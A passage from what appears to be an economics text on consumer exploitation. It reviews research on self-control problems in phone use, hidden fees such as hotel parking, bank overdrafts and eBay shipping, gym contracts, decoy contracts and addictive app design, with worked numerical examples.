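Researchers can learn more than we know about Nora by offering people limits and seeing what they will pay for them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this in 2020 for *Digital Addiction* (2021), with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. The participants installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day.

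The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately. Setting limits was optional and unpaid. About 89 per cent of the group set limits tight enough to matter, and 78 per cent still had them in the final weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, compared with people who had no limits. They spent roughly half of that time on other phone apps instead.

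To find out how much people valued the limits, the researchers offered them a series of choices between keeping the limits for three more weeks and receiving a sum of money instead. They carried out the choices of a small random group, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. On average, people were willing to forgo 4.20 dollars to keep the limits. About 58 per cent were willing to forgo something, and 20 per cent more than 10 dollars. It is hard to see why people would forgo money to restrict their own phone use unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

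Another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two results to estimate the strength of temptation. A price of 2.50 dollars an hour cut daily use by 56 minutes. The limits cut it by 24 minutes in the first three weeks, about as much as a price of 1.09 dollars an hour would have. They treat that price as a measure of the extra pull that people feel in the moment and would not endorse in advance. Habit magnifies this pull, because each extra minute a day over three weeks adds about a third of a minute a day over the next three. They calculate that permanently removing temptation would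 eventually lower use by 48 minutes a day, which gives their headline estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

The 16 per cent comes directly from the experiment, but the 31 per cent depends on the model. The model predicts that the effect of the limits would grow as habits faded, but Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that it shrank slightly. Most of their alternative calculations, however, gave a figure above 31 per cent. The participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect.

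The averages combine people who differ widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The same people's phone use can also look like a considerable problem when judged by what they pay to restrain themselves, but a small one when judged by their reported happiness. Both the limits and the payments brought people's phone use closer to what they called ideal, and reduced habits such as losing sleep over the phone. But the payments improved an overall index of wellbeing only modestly, mostly through better concentration, and the limits had no statistically significant effect on it. Neither clearly changed happiness, anxiety or depression.

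The experiment also helps to interpret refusals like Nora's. Only about 5 per cent of people in the opening survey used an app to limit their phone use, yet most of those who were later offered limits and shown how to use them used them. Failing to look for a limit is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't want one. Nora turned down an actual offer, which is stronger evidence, but she may have had any of several reasons. She may like her evenings as they are. She may know that she would move to another site, as Mollie could move to another casino. Or she may believe that she will stop without help.

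A researcher could test this last explanation by asking her to predict next month's spending and comparing the prediction with the bill. Allcott and colleagues ran an equivalent test on phone use. People without limits or payments repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. The error is small, so most of these people had a fair idea of how much they would use their phones.

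### Is there a true preference underneath?

All these corrections could rest on a false picture of the mind. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to treating odd choices as mistakes and reconstructing what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this practice, which they call preference purification, assumes that each of us contains a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants.

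Suppose a diner takes cake or fruit, whichever comes first on the counter. He knows what both contain and reasons correctly, but he may never have had a settled preference between them. Nora may be similar. Without the lights, the habit and the morning gloom, she may have no underlying preference for stopping or playing.

This objection affects the 31 per cent more than the 4.20 dollars. The 31 per cent depends on Allcott and colleagues counting what people want in advance as their preference and the extra pull in the moment as temptation, which is the kind of division that Infante and colleagues reject. But people did give up money for limits, whether or not we accept that division.

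Bernheim and Rangel can give a different reply, because they define welfare by choices and don't claim to uncover anything beneath them. They still need reasons for discarding some choices, but these concern whether the person understood the options, which we can often check. Ann, who thought the slot machine was due to pay out, can learn the odds and say that she was wrong, so we can discard her choice without imagining another self inside her.

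Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain what purification is for without assuming an inner rational agent. We could then criticise Nora's attitudes for conflicting without supposing that part of her has already resolved the conflict. But she could resolve it by giving up the game or the wish to stop, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

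The objection also works against sellers, because if Nora has no true preference, the site cannot defend itself by claiming to give her what she truly wants. Sugden's response is to judge markets by the opportunities they offer people rather than by whether they satisfy preferences. This view is part of the case for consumer sovereignty.

The definition of exploitation used here doesn't require an inner rational agent. A buyer's informed and considered judgement can be a decision that she makes, or that we have good evidence she would make, when she is calm, knows the facts and forecasts her own behaviour accurately. Some people won't have a stable judgement of this kind, and the definition doesn't apply to them. Nora's case is still open. The site is earning money from a choice she rejects if her forecasts keep failing and she accepts the limit once she has seen this, but not if she sees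 her record and still wants to play.

### Persuasion, high prices and harm

Persuasion can change what people buy without exploiting them. A friend's enthusiasm or a good advertisement may lead a man to buy a bicycle he had never thought of owning. If he knows what he paid and would buy it again, the seller has persuaded him without exploiting him. A similar test applies to product features. Allcott and colleagues suggest in their brief that a feature is addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more use in future. Extra time spent doesn't distinguish the two, since a gripping drama and an endless feed may both add an hour to the evening. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that addictive and engaging features are hard to tell apart and call for more research.

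A high price isn't exploitation in this sense either. Suppose the only shop on a desert road charges 9 dollars for a bottle of water. A thirsty driver may resent the price and still be right to pay it, with full knowledge and no lapse of self-control. Many people would call that exploitation in the everyday sense, but the remedy is a competing shop. A low price, by contrast, can be a means of exploitation. The travel agent's customers in the previous section bought the worthless extra because the ticket was cheap, and competition might do nothing for them.

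Harm doesn't prove exploitation either. A climber who knows the risks and breaks a leg is harmed, but the shop that sold her the rope didn't exploit her. A consumer can also be exploited without being harmed overall. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay. A person may be better off with a product than without it and still lose something to a design she would switch off if she could.

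Finally, sellers can exploit consumers without intending to. A company might show half its users one version of a page and half another, then keep the version that earns more. If that version earns more because people find it hard to stop using it, the company is profiting from a weakness, even if nobody there has noticed. The seller's intention may matter for blame or in court, but it doesn't change how much the buyer loses.

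## Hidden charges that survive competition

Nora knew what each game cost her, so it was hard to say whether she was making a mistake. A charge that the buyer overlooks is easier to judge. If a hotel guest would have left her car at home had she known that parking cost 20 dollars, the hotel has earned that money from her mistake. She is like Ben, who didn't notice his stake, and not like Carl, who couldn't walk past the machine.

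The honest rivals that Thornton describes should be good at removing this kind of exploitation. The economist Shapiro made roughly this prediction in 1995 about manufacturers who sell cheap equipment and expensive supplies. He expected some of them to win over buyers by cutting the price of supplies and disclosing the cost of the whole package. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, showed how he could be wrong.

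Hiding a price shouldn't work on careful customers. If a bank doesn't disclose a fee, they assume it is very high, so a bank with moderate fees gains by publishing them. Eventually only the most expensive banks don't publish their fees, and customers can infer that those fees are high. Yet Gabaix and Laibson cite a British survey in which half the respondents had no information about what their own bank charged for common services. In another survey, only 3 per cent of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink can cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. On Hewlett-Packard's website at the time, shoppers had to click through more pages to find the cost of printing than to find anything else about a printer.

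### A hotel that hides its parking fee

Gabaix and Laibson separate a base good, such as a hotel room, from an add-on that guests can avoid, such as parking or phone calls. Hotels first set both prices and decide whether to advertise the add-on's price or hide it, which makes it a shrouded attribute. Advertising is free in the model, so its cost can't explain why a hotel would hide the price. Guests then choose a hotel. Naive guests compare only room prices because they don't think about the add-on. Sophisticated guests expect a hidden price to be as high as the hotel can set it, and they can make an effort in advance to avoid it, such as coming by taxi. After arriving, every guest who hasn't made other arrangements buys the add-on.

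The hotel can't charge whatever it likes for parking, because at some point guests would complain, leave or go to a regulator. The model therefore caps the add-on's price.

Suppose a room costs the hotel 100 dollars to provide and the add-on costs it nothing. The cap is 20 dollars, avoiding the add-on takes 5 dollars' worth of trouble, and half the guests are naive. A hotel that hides the add-on collects 20 dollars from each naive guest, or 10 dollars per guest on average. Competition pushes the room price down by the same amount, to 90 dollars. Naive guests pay 110 dollars in total, while sophisticated guests pay 90 and go to 5 dollars' worth of trouble, for a total of 95. The hotel receives an average of 100 dollars per guest and breaks even.

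Now an honest hotel opens nearby. It has no hidden revenue to subsidise its rooms, so it must charge 100 with parking included. It puts up a sign about its rival's parking fee. A naive guest reads the sign and realises that she was about to pay 110 at the first hotel, but could avoid the fee there for 5 dollars of trouble. She goes back to the first hotel, where her stay now costs her 95. The honest hotel has saved her 15 dollars and gained nothing, while the first hotel has lost 20 dollars of revenue. This is the curse of debiasing, which also affected the travel agent who warned his customers about the worthless extra.

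The curse depends on the subsidy being larger than the trouble. Write α for the naive share of guests, P for the cap and e for the cost of avoiding the add-on. Hiding the add-on lowers the room price by αP, and a sophisticated guest spends e to escape the charge, so she prefers the hotel with the hidden fee if αP is greater than e. Dividing both sides by P gives Gabaix and Laibson's condition for shrouding:

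α > e / P

In the example, e/P is a quarter and half the guests are naive, so hotels can keep hiding the fee. The table changes one number at a time. An honest hotel charges 100 dollars in every row.

| Change to the example | Room price if hotels hide the add-on | Naive guest pays | Sophisticated guest bears | Can hiding survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 110 | 95 | Yes |
| Only a fifth of guests are naive | 96 | 116 | 101 | No |
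| Avoiding the add-on costs 15 | 90 | 110 | 105 | No |
| A law caps the add-on at 8 | 96 | 104 | 101 | No |

In the last three rows, anyone who understands the charge is better off at the honest hotel. Hotels then advertise the add-on and price it at e, just low enough that nobody bothers to avoid it, and every guest pays 100 in total. A legal cap can therefore lead hotels to advertise the add-on as well as lower the fee, because a small enough fee no longer funds a discount that would keep informed guests from leaving.

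### Who pays and who gains

No hotel earns an unusual profit in this example, yet each naive guest pays 10 dollars more than her stay costs the hotel. Half of that makes a sophisticated guest 5 dollars better off than she would be at an honest hotel. The other 5 dollars are wasted on her effort to avoid an add-on that the hotel could supply at no cost.

The customers who understand the scheme best therefore have a reason to keep quiet about it. The hotel can't turn them away, because it can't tell them from naive guests when they book.

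In Gabaix and Laibson's opening example, all the guests start out naive. The room sells for 80 dollars and each guest spends 20 on extras, for a total of 100, exactly what the stay costs the hotel. Nobody is overcharged overall, although nobody has noticed the price of the extras. Naive guests as a group lose money only when other guests take the cheap rooms and avoid the extras. A single guest who learned about the extras would save money, but if all of them learned, the room price would rise to replace the lost revenue. By the definition used here, the hotel still exploits the naive guest, because she would refuse the extras if she knew about them, even though competition has already returned the money to her through a lower room price.

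Even when the condition for shrouding holds, hotels may not hide the fee. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, an advertisement reaches only some of the naive guests. If it would reach more than half of them in the hotel example, the market has two equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs. When every hotel hides its fee, none gains by being the first to advertise. But if hotels are already advertising, fewer than a quarter of guests remain naive, too few to pay for a discount, so no hotel gains by going back to hiding its fee.

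### When the advertised price can't fall

In the hotel example, competition reduces the exploitation by lowering the room price. If guests couldn't avoid the parking fee, competition would return all of it to them, because every guest would pay 80 for the room and 20 for parking. But some prices can't fall far enough for this to happen. For example, a bank that paid people to open accounts would attract customers who took the money and never used the account.

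*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets with such a floor under the advertised price. In its basic model, all customers are naive and nobody can avoid the hidden charge. A firm can reveal every firm's charges to everybody at no cost.

Suppose an account costs a bank $20 a year to run and is worth $28 to a customer, and the bank can collect up to $50 in hidden charges. If the opening fee could be negative, competing banks would pay each customer $30 to sign up, and the customer would pay $20 overall, the true cost. Because the fee can't go below zero, banks advertise free accounts, each customer pays $50 for something worth $28, and the bank makes $30 per customer.

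Whether a bank reveals the charges now depends on the number of banks. If three banks share 1,200 customers equally, each earns 12,000. A bank that revealed the charges could win all 1,200, but informed customers wouldn't pay more than 28, so it would earn at most 8 on each, or 9,600 in total. It therefore keeps the charges hidden. If a fourth bank enters, each has only 300 customers and earns 9,000, so revealing the charges becomes more profitable. Once customers understand the full price, the banks compete on it and drive it down to 20. Here free entry works as Thornton says, because each new competitor reduces the profit that the others would give up by revealing the charges.

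The result is different if the account is worth only 15 to customers, less than it costs to run. Informed customers wouldn't pay enough to cover the cost, so a bank that revealed the charges couldn't sell the account at a profit. No bank reveals them, however many banks compete. Heidhues and colleagues infer that if an industry attracts many new firms and the charges stay hidden, its product is probably worth less than it costs. But they also find that deception is more likely to last if revealing the charges is expensive or reaches only some customers. Firms may therefore be hiding charges on a product worth more than it costs because advertising costs too much.

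Sophisticated customers give banks a reason to reveal hidden charges only when the account is worth more than it costs to provide. Suppose a quarter of the 1,200 customers anticipate the charges and refuse to open an account worth 28. The three banks then share 900 naive customers and earn 9,000 each, so any one of them would rather reveal the charges and sell to everyone. For the account worth 15, sophisticated customers make no difference, because they would never buy it at a price that covers its cost.

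A better product in the same market can even protect a bad one. Suppose the banks also sell a plain account with no hidden charges, which gives customers more for what it costs. Sophisticated customers choose it, while naive customers take the "free" account because it looks cheaper. If a bank explained the hidden charges, its naive customers would move to the plain account, on which competition has left no profit. The deception therefore survives however many banks compete, and in this case sophisticated customers put no pressure on the banks to stop. Heidhues and colleagues apply this reasoning to credit cards and to investment funds, whose fees are covered in a separate section.

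A profit of 30 dollars per customer is compatible with free entry because it excludes the cost of winning customers. Banks may spend all of it on opening branches, advertising and paying agents to bring customers in, and earn only a normal return. In that case, competition leaves the exploitation in place and adds waste, since the spending goes mostly into promoting the worse product.

### Memory chips

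Field studies can test parts of these models, though no single study tests a whole market. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied online shops that relied on Pricewatch, a price search engine for computer parts. According to teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, Pricewatch ranked sellers by price within narrow categories that didn't specify quality or warranty terms.

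Ellison and Ellison collected hourly prices for a year in four categories of memory modules and matched them with the sales of a firm that ran several computer-parts websites. In an early version of the study, they estimated a price elasticity of minus 50 for the cheapest modules, which means that a 1 per cent price rise would cut the firm's sales of them by roughly 40 to 50 per cent.

Shops responded by listing a poor module at a very low price and trying to sell a better one to anyone who clicked through. Customers were much less sensitive to the prices of some of these better modules. Ellison and Ellison found that the resulting markups were high enough for efficient shops to survive. Sellers thus responded to a very transparent market by making it less transparent, and the extra revenue may have kept some of them in business.

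This is strong evidence that sellers can escape price competition by making comparison harder, but weaker evidence of exploitation. A customer who comes for the cheap module, sees a better one and pays more for it may be happy with the choice. To tell whether customers were exploited, we would need to know whether they would have bought the same module from the same shop if they had seen all the prices and qualities side by side.

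### Shipping charges

The winner of an online auction can't avoid the shipping charge. In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions, 40 for music CDs and 40 for Xbox games. They held the minimum total price constant and varied its split between opening bid and shipping. A CD with a $4 minimum total might start at $4 with free shipping, or at $0.01 with $3.99 shipping. A bidder who adds the two up has no reason to prefer either one. But according to Newswise, auctions with a low opening bid and high shipping attracted more bidders, drew them earlier and raised more money.

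*Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* (Brown, Hossain and Morgan, 2010) used field and natural experiments in online auctions to vary the size of the shipping charge and whether the seller disclosed it. Raising a hidden charge increased the seller's revenue, and changes in the number of bidders didn't explain this. But sellers with low shipping charges did better by disclosing them. A seller could not gain by revealing a small charge if bidders ignored hidden ones, so at least some bidders seem to suspect that a hidden charge is high, as sophisticated buyers do in Gabaix and Laibson's model.

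The working-paper version of *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* reports that after eBay began to display shipping fees prominently, sellers no longer gained by moving part of the price into shipping, and their average revenue seems to have risen. This is a before-and-after comparison, so the rise could have had other causes. Still, it is a reason to doubt that sellers as a group were profiting from the old arrangement. No individual seller could have changed every listing at once, as eBay could.

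### Turkish overdrafts

Yapi Kredi, one of Turkey's largest banks, charged 60 per cent a year on overdrafts, more than credit cards usually cost. Its customers could easily miss this because Turkish banks included the overdraft limit in the amount shown as "available to withdraw", and an advertisement might offer half off the interest charges without mentioning the rate.

In *Unshrouding*, Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues (2018) worked with the bank to test how customers responded when it mentioned the price. From September to December 2012, the bank sent text messages to 108,000 customers who had not overdrawn in the previous few months. The researchers randomly varied the content. Some messages offered 50 per cent off the overdraft rate, some said an overdraft was available but gave no price, and others promoted only debit cards or automatic bill payments.

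The discount made customers 1.2 percentage points less likely to overdraw than customers whose message mentioned overdrafts but no price, against a baseline of 31 per cent. The standard error was 0.4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop was 1.7 points when the message combined the discount with an offer on debit card use. It was 0.7 points when the message offered only the discount, which could be chance. Messages that mentioned overdrafts without the price raised the likelihood of overdrawing by about 0.9 points compared with messages that didn't mention overdrafts at all.

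A half-price offer shouldn't put off customers who already know the price. The best explanation is that many customers had underestimated the cost or forgotten about it, and the offer drew their attention to it. Discounts on debit card use and bill payments, whose prices the bank did not hide, had no such effect.

But the effect was small. The 1.2-point drop means that about one in 26 people who would have overdrawn did not, and the changes faded soon after the messages stopped. Alan and colleagues reasonably conclude that a bank has little incentive to remind its own customers of the price, but they didn't test what a rival would gain by telling those customers. Turkish banking also lacked free entry in any strong sense. Only about 30 banks were licensed to take deposits, and the five largest held more than half the market.

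The banks also appear to have kept some of the hidden revenue. When the government announced a ceiling on overdraft prices, bank shares fell by 1.4 per cent, and shares in the bank that relied most on overdrafts fell by 2.1 per cent. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, competition passes the hidden revenue on to customers, so a ceiling would not reduce profits. The fall in share prices fits better with the model of Heidhues and colleagues, in which a free account can't get any cheaper, or with a market that has too few competitors.

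### When it pays to tell customers

This result depends on what customers do once they know about the hidden fee. In the hotel example, they return to the hotel that hides its fee because the fee is easy to avoid. If it were hard to avoid, the honest hotel could win them. Gabaix and Laibson also assume that a guest who learns about one hotel's fee becomes wary of every hotel's fee. In their 2005 working paper, they note that guests may instead become wary only of the hotel in the advertisement, which they expect would further discourage hotels from disclosing fees.

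Heidhues and colleagues show that a low-cost firm may gain by exposing hidden charges when its rivals are better at collecting them. Suppose one firm can supply a product for $90 and hide a charge of $10, while its rivals have costs of $100 and can hide $25. The rivals can advertise a price of $75, which the low-cost firm can't match without a loss. If it reveals everyone's charges, it can sell at just under $100 and earn almost $10 per customer. A firm with a large enough advantage in the better of two products may also gain by explaining what is wrong with the worse one. And if customers haven't noticed a feature that they would gladly pay for, sellers will tell them about it, because the information doesn't discourage anyone from buying.

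Firms can have other reasons to keep quiet about hidden charges. An advertisement explaining them costs money and also teaches rivals' customers, and customers who learn the full price may decide to buy nothing. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a 50-dollar printer. At 10 pages a day and 10 cents a page, printing costs 1,460 dollars over four years, and someone who saw that figure in the shop might not buy any printer. Naive customers may also learn about a fee by paying it, which a later section covers, but new charges and new customers keep appearing.

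Regulators can require firms to disclose charges, but disclosure is easier for some products than for others. A printer's cost per page can be printed on the box, but no single number sums up the separate fees for the thousands of services available through a bank account. Websites that add charges step by step during a purchase raise further problems, which are better treated as manipulative design.

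Consumer magazines don't suffer from the curse of debiasing, because they don't sell rooms or printers. But they can have reasons to give bad advice even if they take no money from the companies they review. Gabaix and Laibson observe that personal finance magazines tend to recommend actively managing a portfolio, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazine.

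## Products that trade on weak self-control

A reminder of the price put some Turkish bank customers off overdrawing, but it would do little for Carl or Mollie, who already know what gambling costs them. So the results about hidden charges don't settle how competition works when the problem is temptation. Someone buying a packet of cigarettes can see the product and the price, but she may misjudge how many packets she will buy this year, and she may not believe a rival seller who tells her.

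Naive customers misjudge their future use and pick the wrong deal, while sophisticated customers foresee their use and look for a way to restrain themselves, though the market may not offer one.

### Pricing for people who misjudge themselves

In 2004, DellaVigna and Malmendier worked out how a profit-seeking firm would treat present-biased customers who are only partly aware of their bias. Their *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) studied health club members who seem to have misjudged their own self-control.

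Their theory separates goods that take effort now and bring benefits later, such as exercise, from goods that bring pleasure now and costs later, such as credit card spending. Customers expect to use the first kind more than they will, so firms charge less than cost for each use and make up the difference with a fixed fee. Suppose a visit costs a gym 5 dollars. The gym charges nothing at the door and 40 dollars a month. A woman who expects to come ten times thinks she is getting 50 dollars' worth of visits, but she comes four times and costs the gym 20 dollars. If all members were like her, competition between gyms would push the fee down to 20 dollars.

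Customers expect to use tempting goods less than they will, so firms charge more than cost for each use and attract people with an upfront benefit. Suppose each unit costs a firm 1 dollar, and a naive customer expects to use 2 units but will use 6. One firm charges 1 dollar a unit, so she expects to pay it 2 dollars. Another charges 3 dollars a unit and pays 12 dollars for joining, so she expects to pay 6 dollars and come out 6 dollars ahead. She joins the second firm, uses 6 units and pays 18 dollars, or 6 dollars after the bonus, for units she would have declined had she foreseen using them. Her net payment equals the firm's cost, so the firm breaks even.

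| Price per unit | Bonus that lets the firm break even | What she expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pays 2 | Pays 6 |
| 2 | 6 | Gains 2 | Pays 6 |
| 3 | 12 | Gains 6 | Pays 6 |

Each extra dollar on the unit price makes the offer look 4 dollars better, because she expects to pay that dollar twice and the firm expects to collect it six times. Write q for the units she will use, q̂ for the units she expects to use, c for the cost of a unit and p for its price. The firm can afford a bonus of q(p − c), so she expects to pay:

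q̂p − q(p − c) = qc − (q − q̂)p

When a consumer uses more than she forecasts (q > q̂), a higher unit price looks like a better deal to her. If she forecast her use correctly, the price would drop out of the expression and the firm would gain nothing by raising it.

She would also have paid 6 dollars for 6 units at the plain firm, so competition has not overcharged her. She is harmed by the use itself, and a bonus can't restore lost sleep or undo a broken promise. The contract also gives the bonus firm a reason to tempt her, because once she has joined, it makes 2 dollars on each extra unit she uses, while the plain firm would gain nothing.

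A tempted customer can also lose money if other customers are more temperate. Suppose half of all customers really do use only 2 units. At 3 dollars a unit, the firm can then afford a bonus of only 8 dollars. After the bonus, the temperate customers come out 2 dollars ahead, and the tempted ones pay 10 dollars for units that cost the firm 6.

A high unit price does not prove exploitation, though. If it led her to use 4 units instead of 6, she might be better off with the bonus firm, and a customer who knew her own weakness might choose it for that reason. To tell such a choice from exploitation, we need to know what customers expected when they signed up.

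The theory also predicts that firms selling either kind of good will make it inconvenient to leave and put charges late in the contract. Customers underestimate how likely they are to renew, so they pay little attention to the cost of renewing.

### Paying for visits that never happen

DellaVigna and Malmendier obtained records from three New England health clubs, covering 7,752 members who joined from April 1997 on. The data span about three years and include each member's contract and daily attendance, which staff recorded by swiping cards.

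Two of the clubs sold a monthly membership for 70 to 85 dollars, which renewed automatically until the member cancelled. An annual membership cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year unless the member renewed it. People could also pay 12 dollars a visit or buy ten visits for 100 dollars. Many employers subsidised memberships, so the calculation of what people paid per visit includes only members who paid more than 70 dollars a month themselves.

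Gym members on monthly contracts went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that 80 per cent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. The average member paid roughly $1,400 over the whole membership and could have saved about $600 of it.

Members predicted 9.5 visits a month but made 4.17. If they had bought the pass to make themselves go, as the Claremont reviewer suggested, their forecasts should have been about right. At the rate they predicted, a monthly fee of 80 dollars works out at less than 8.50 dollars a visit, so the membership would have been a sensible purchase if they had gone as often as they expected.

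Their cancellations are further evidence. Monthly members pay extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after a year. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the membership. At 80 dollars a month, that member paid about 185 dollars after they had stopped going.

Other explanations account for some of these findings. People who forget to cancel would stay enrolled too long, but forgetting doesn't explain why they chose the wrong contract. People who dislike paying at the door might accept a higher price, but they would have no reason to overestimate their visits. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that pressure from sales staff could account for most of the findings, though not for the gap between forecasts and visits. They favour overconfidence, either about future self-control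 or about how easy exercise will become. Their data don't distinguish between the two, so the study is better evidence that people misjudge their future behaviour than that present bias is the reason.

The clubs openly sold the cheaper ten-visit pass at the same desk, and most of their competitors also let people pay by the visit (82 of 97 clubs surveyed around Boston). The industry was fragmented, with almost 17,000 clubs in the United States and few companies operating in more than ten states. Competing clubs offered the better deal, but these members didn't choose it. A club could have told newcomers to expect four visits a month, but this would have helped only those who believed they would behave like other members.

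Exercise isn't a temptation, so a gym member loses money and perhaps fitness, but not what Mollie loses. The misjudgement does carry over to tempting products, and it persisted even when the price was displayed.

### Longer contracts

Models of present-biased customers usually cover only three periods. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, allowed any number of periods and found that the harm from naivety can almost disappear under competition.

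In an example using their model, Eve has 81 dollars to spend over three months. Her enjoyment each month is the square root of what she spends, so 36 dollars brings 6 units, and each additional dollar adds less than the one before. She counts everything after the current month at half its value, but believes she will be perfectly patient in later months. If she followed her long-run preferences, she would spend 27 dollars every month. With only a savings account, she spends 54 dollars in the first month and plans to split the rest equally. In the second month, she instead spends 21.60 dollars and leaves 5.40 for the third.

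Now a firm takes over Eve's income and offers her 36 dollars in the first month, followed by a choice. She can take nothing in the second month and 225 in the third, or 36 in the second and 9 in the third. She signs because she expects to wait for the 225. But in the second month, the later money counts for half, and she narrowly prefers the 36 and 9. The 225 is a decoy, and the firm breaks even by paying out 81 dollars in total.

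| Eve's situation | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her best long-run plan | 27 | 27 | 27 | 15.6 |
| Contract with a decoy | 36 | 36 | 9 | 15.0 |
| Contract if she knows her bias | 54 | 13.50 | 13.50 | 14.7 |
| Savings account, unaware of her bias | 54 | 21.60 | 5.40 | 14.3 |

The decoy takes advantage of Eve's naivety, yet she does better with it than with the savings account. If the contract runs for more months, the firm keeps offering new decoys. Each month she expects to cut her spending the next month, then puts it off, so her spending stays level until the last month, when she has to cut it. Over three months she loses about 4 per cent of the enjoyment she could have had. If she earned 27 dollars a month for thirty months, she would lose about 0.4 per cent. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that, if people also discount the future steadily, the loss shrinks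 towards zero as the contract lengthens.

Oddly, this result implies that teaching consumers about their bias can make them worse off. If Eve knew her bias, she would recognize the decoy and sign a rigid contract that gives her 54 dollars now, which her impatient self wants, and binds her afterwards. Judged by her long-run preferences, she would be worse off than when she was fooled. For people who know their bias, this loss does not vanish in longer contracts.

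Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Corrigendum*, corrected a gap in the proof. The loss still vanishes in any equilibrium, but an equilibrium may not exist. If the enjoyment money can bring has an upper limit and the customer is rich enough, no decoy is large enough to work, and a firm can always gain by shifting its promises a little further into the future.

The limits that Gottlieb and Zhang themselves prove matter more here. Their result requires the firm to be Eve's only source of credit. If she could borrow 36 dollars elsewhere to get through the second month, she would wait for the 225 dollars and ruin the firm. No firm would then offer a decoy, and she would be back with the savings account, however long the contract. They give credit cards as an example of a market where this condition fails, since people can hold several.

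The firm must also know how impatient Eve is, because a patient customer would sign the same contract and collect the 225. To guard against this, firms distort the contracts they offer, and everyone except the most patient customers saves too little. This loss doesn't shrink with time either.

The result reverses when contracts cover effort instead of spending. The decoy is then a plan to finish all the remaining work next month. The customer postpones some of it every month, and she acts on her short-run impatience for as long as the contract lasts. Exercising and filling in tax forms are closer to this case than to Eve's.

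Gottlieb and Zhang leave open whether their theorem means that markets with long contracts need no correction for present bias, or that the usual models omit something important about markets where the harm is obvious. For tempting products, I think the exceptions to the theorem are the better guide. Mollie has three places to gamble. None of them knew how impatient she was when she first walked in, and she has no long-term contract with any of them.

 

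### Why self-restraint is hard to buy

Sophisticated customers would pay for help, as many people in the phone experiment did to keep their time limits. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan found a similar demand among data entry workers in a year-long experiment. The workers could choose contracts that cut their pay for low output and paid nothing extra for high output. They did so 36 per cent of the time, which makes sense only if they wanted the pressure.

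Their employer gained from the extra work, so it had a reason to offer that pressure. A firm that sells a tempting product would lose sales by helping customers resist it. Suppose a third firm competes with the plain firm and the bonus firm by selling units at 1 dollar, with a cap of 2 per customer. The naive customer expects to use only 2 units anyway, so the cap is worth nothing to her, and she goes to the bonus firm. The sophisticated customer values the cap and signs up, but after her second unit she wants a third, and the plain firm will sell it to her. The cap works only if every seller observes it, as with Mollie's casinos.

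In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues that commitment contracts can also harm people who don't know how weak their self-control is, and presents evidence that people frequently choose the wrong contract. Suppose a man would keep up his savings deposits if missing one cost him 20 dollars, but he believes a 5-dollar penalty will be enough. He signs up for the 5-dollar penalty, misses the deposit anyway and ends up 5 dollars worse off than with no contract. A firm that keeps the penalties has no reason to recommend a larger one, because he would then make his deposits and the firm would collect nothing.

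Competition can lead sellers to help customers restrain themselves when the sellers gain from that restraint and the customers can't easily go elsewhere, but casinos, snack makers and most apps meet neither condition.

### Competition for time

Many apps are free and sell their users' attention to advertisers, so they compete for people's time instead of their money. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2021) models platforms that choose how addictive to make their service. In the model, a more addictive service is worth less to the user overall but makes each further minute more attractive. Culverhouse's *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?*, an article from Kim's business school, mentions intrusive notifications and feeds full of low-quality content as tactics that hold attention but lower quality.

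Competition makes apps worse in this model when attention is scarce. Suppose Fay has two free hours in the evening. If there is only one app, she spends both hours on it. Its owner can't get more of her time by adding notifications, and might lose her by making the app less pleasant. If there are two apps, she gives each an hour. One of them adds notifications and takes half an hour from the other, which then does the same. Fay again spends an hour on each, but both apps are now less pleasant.

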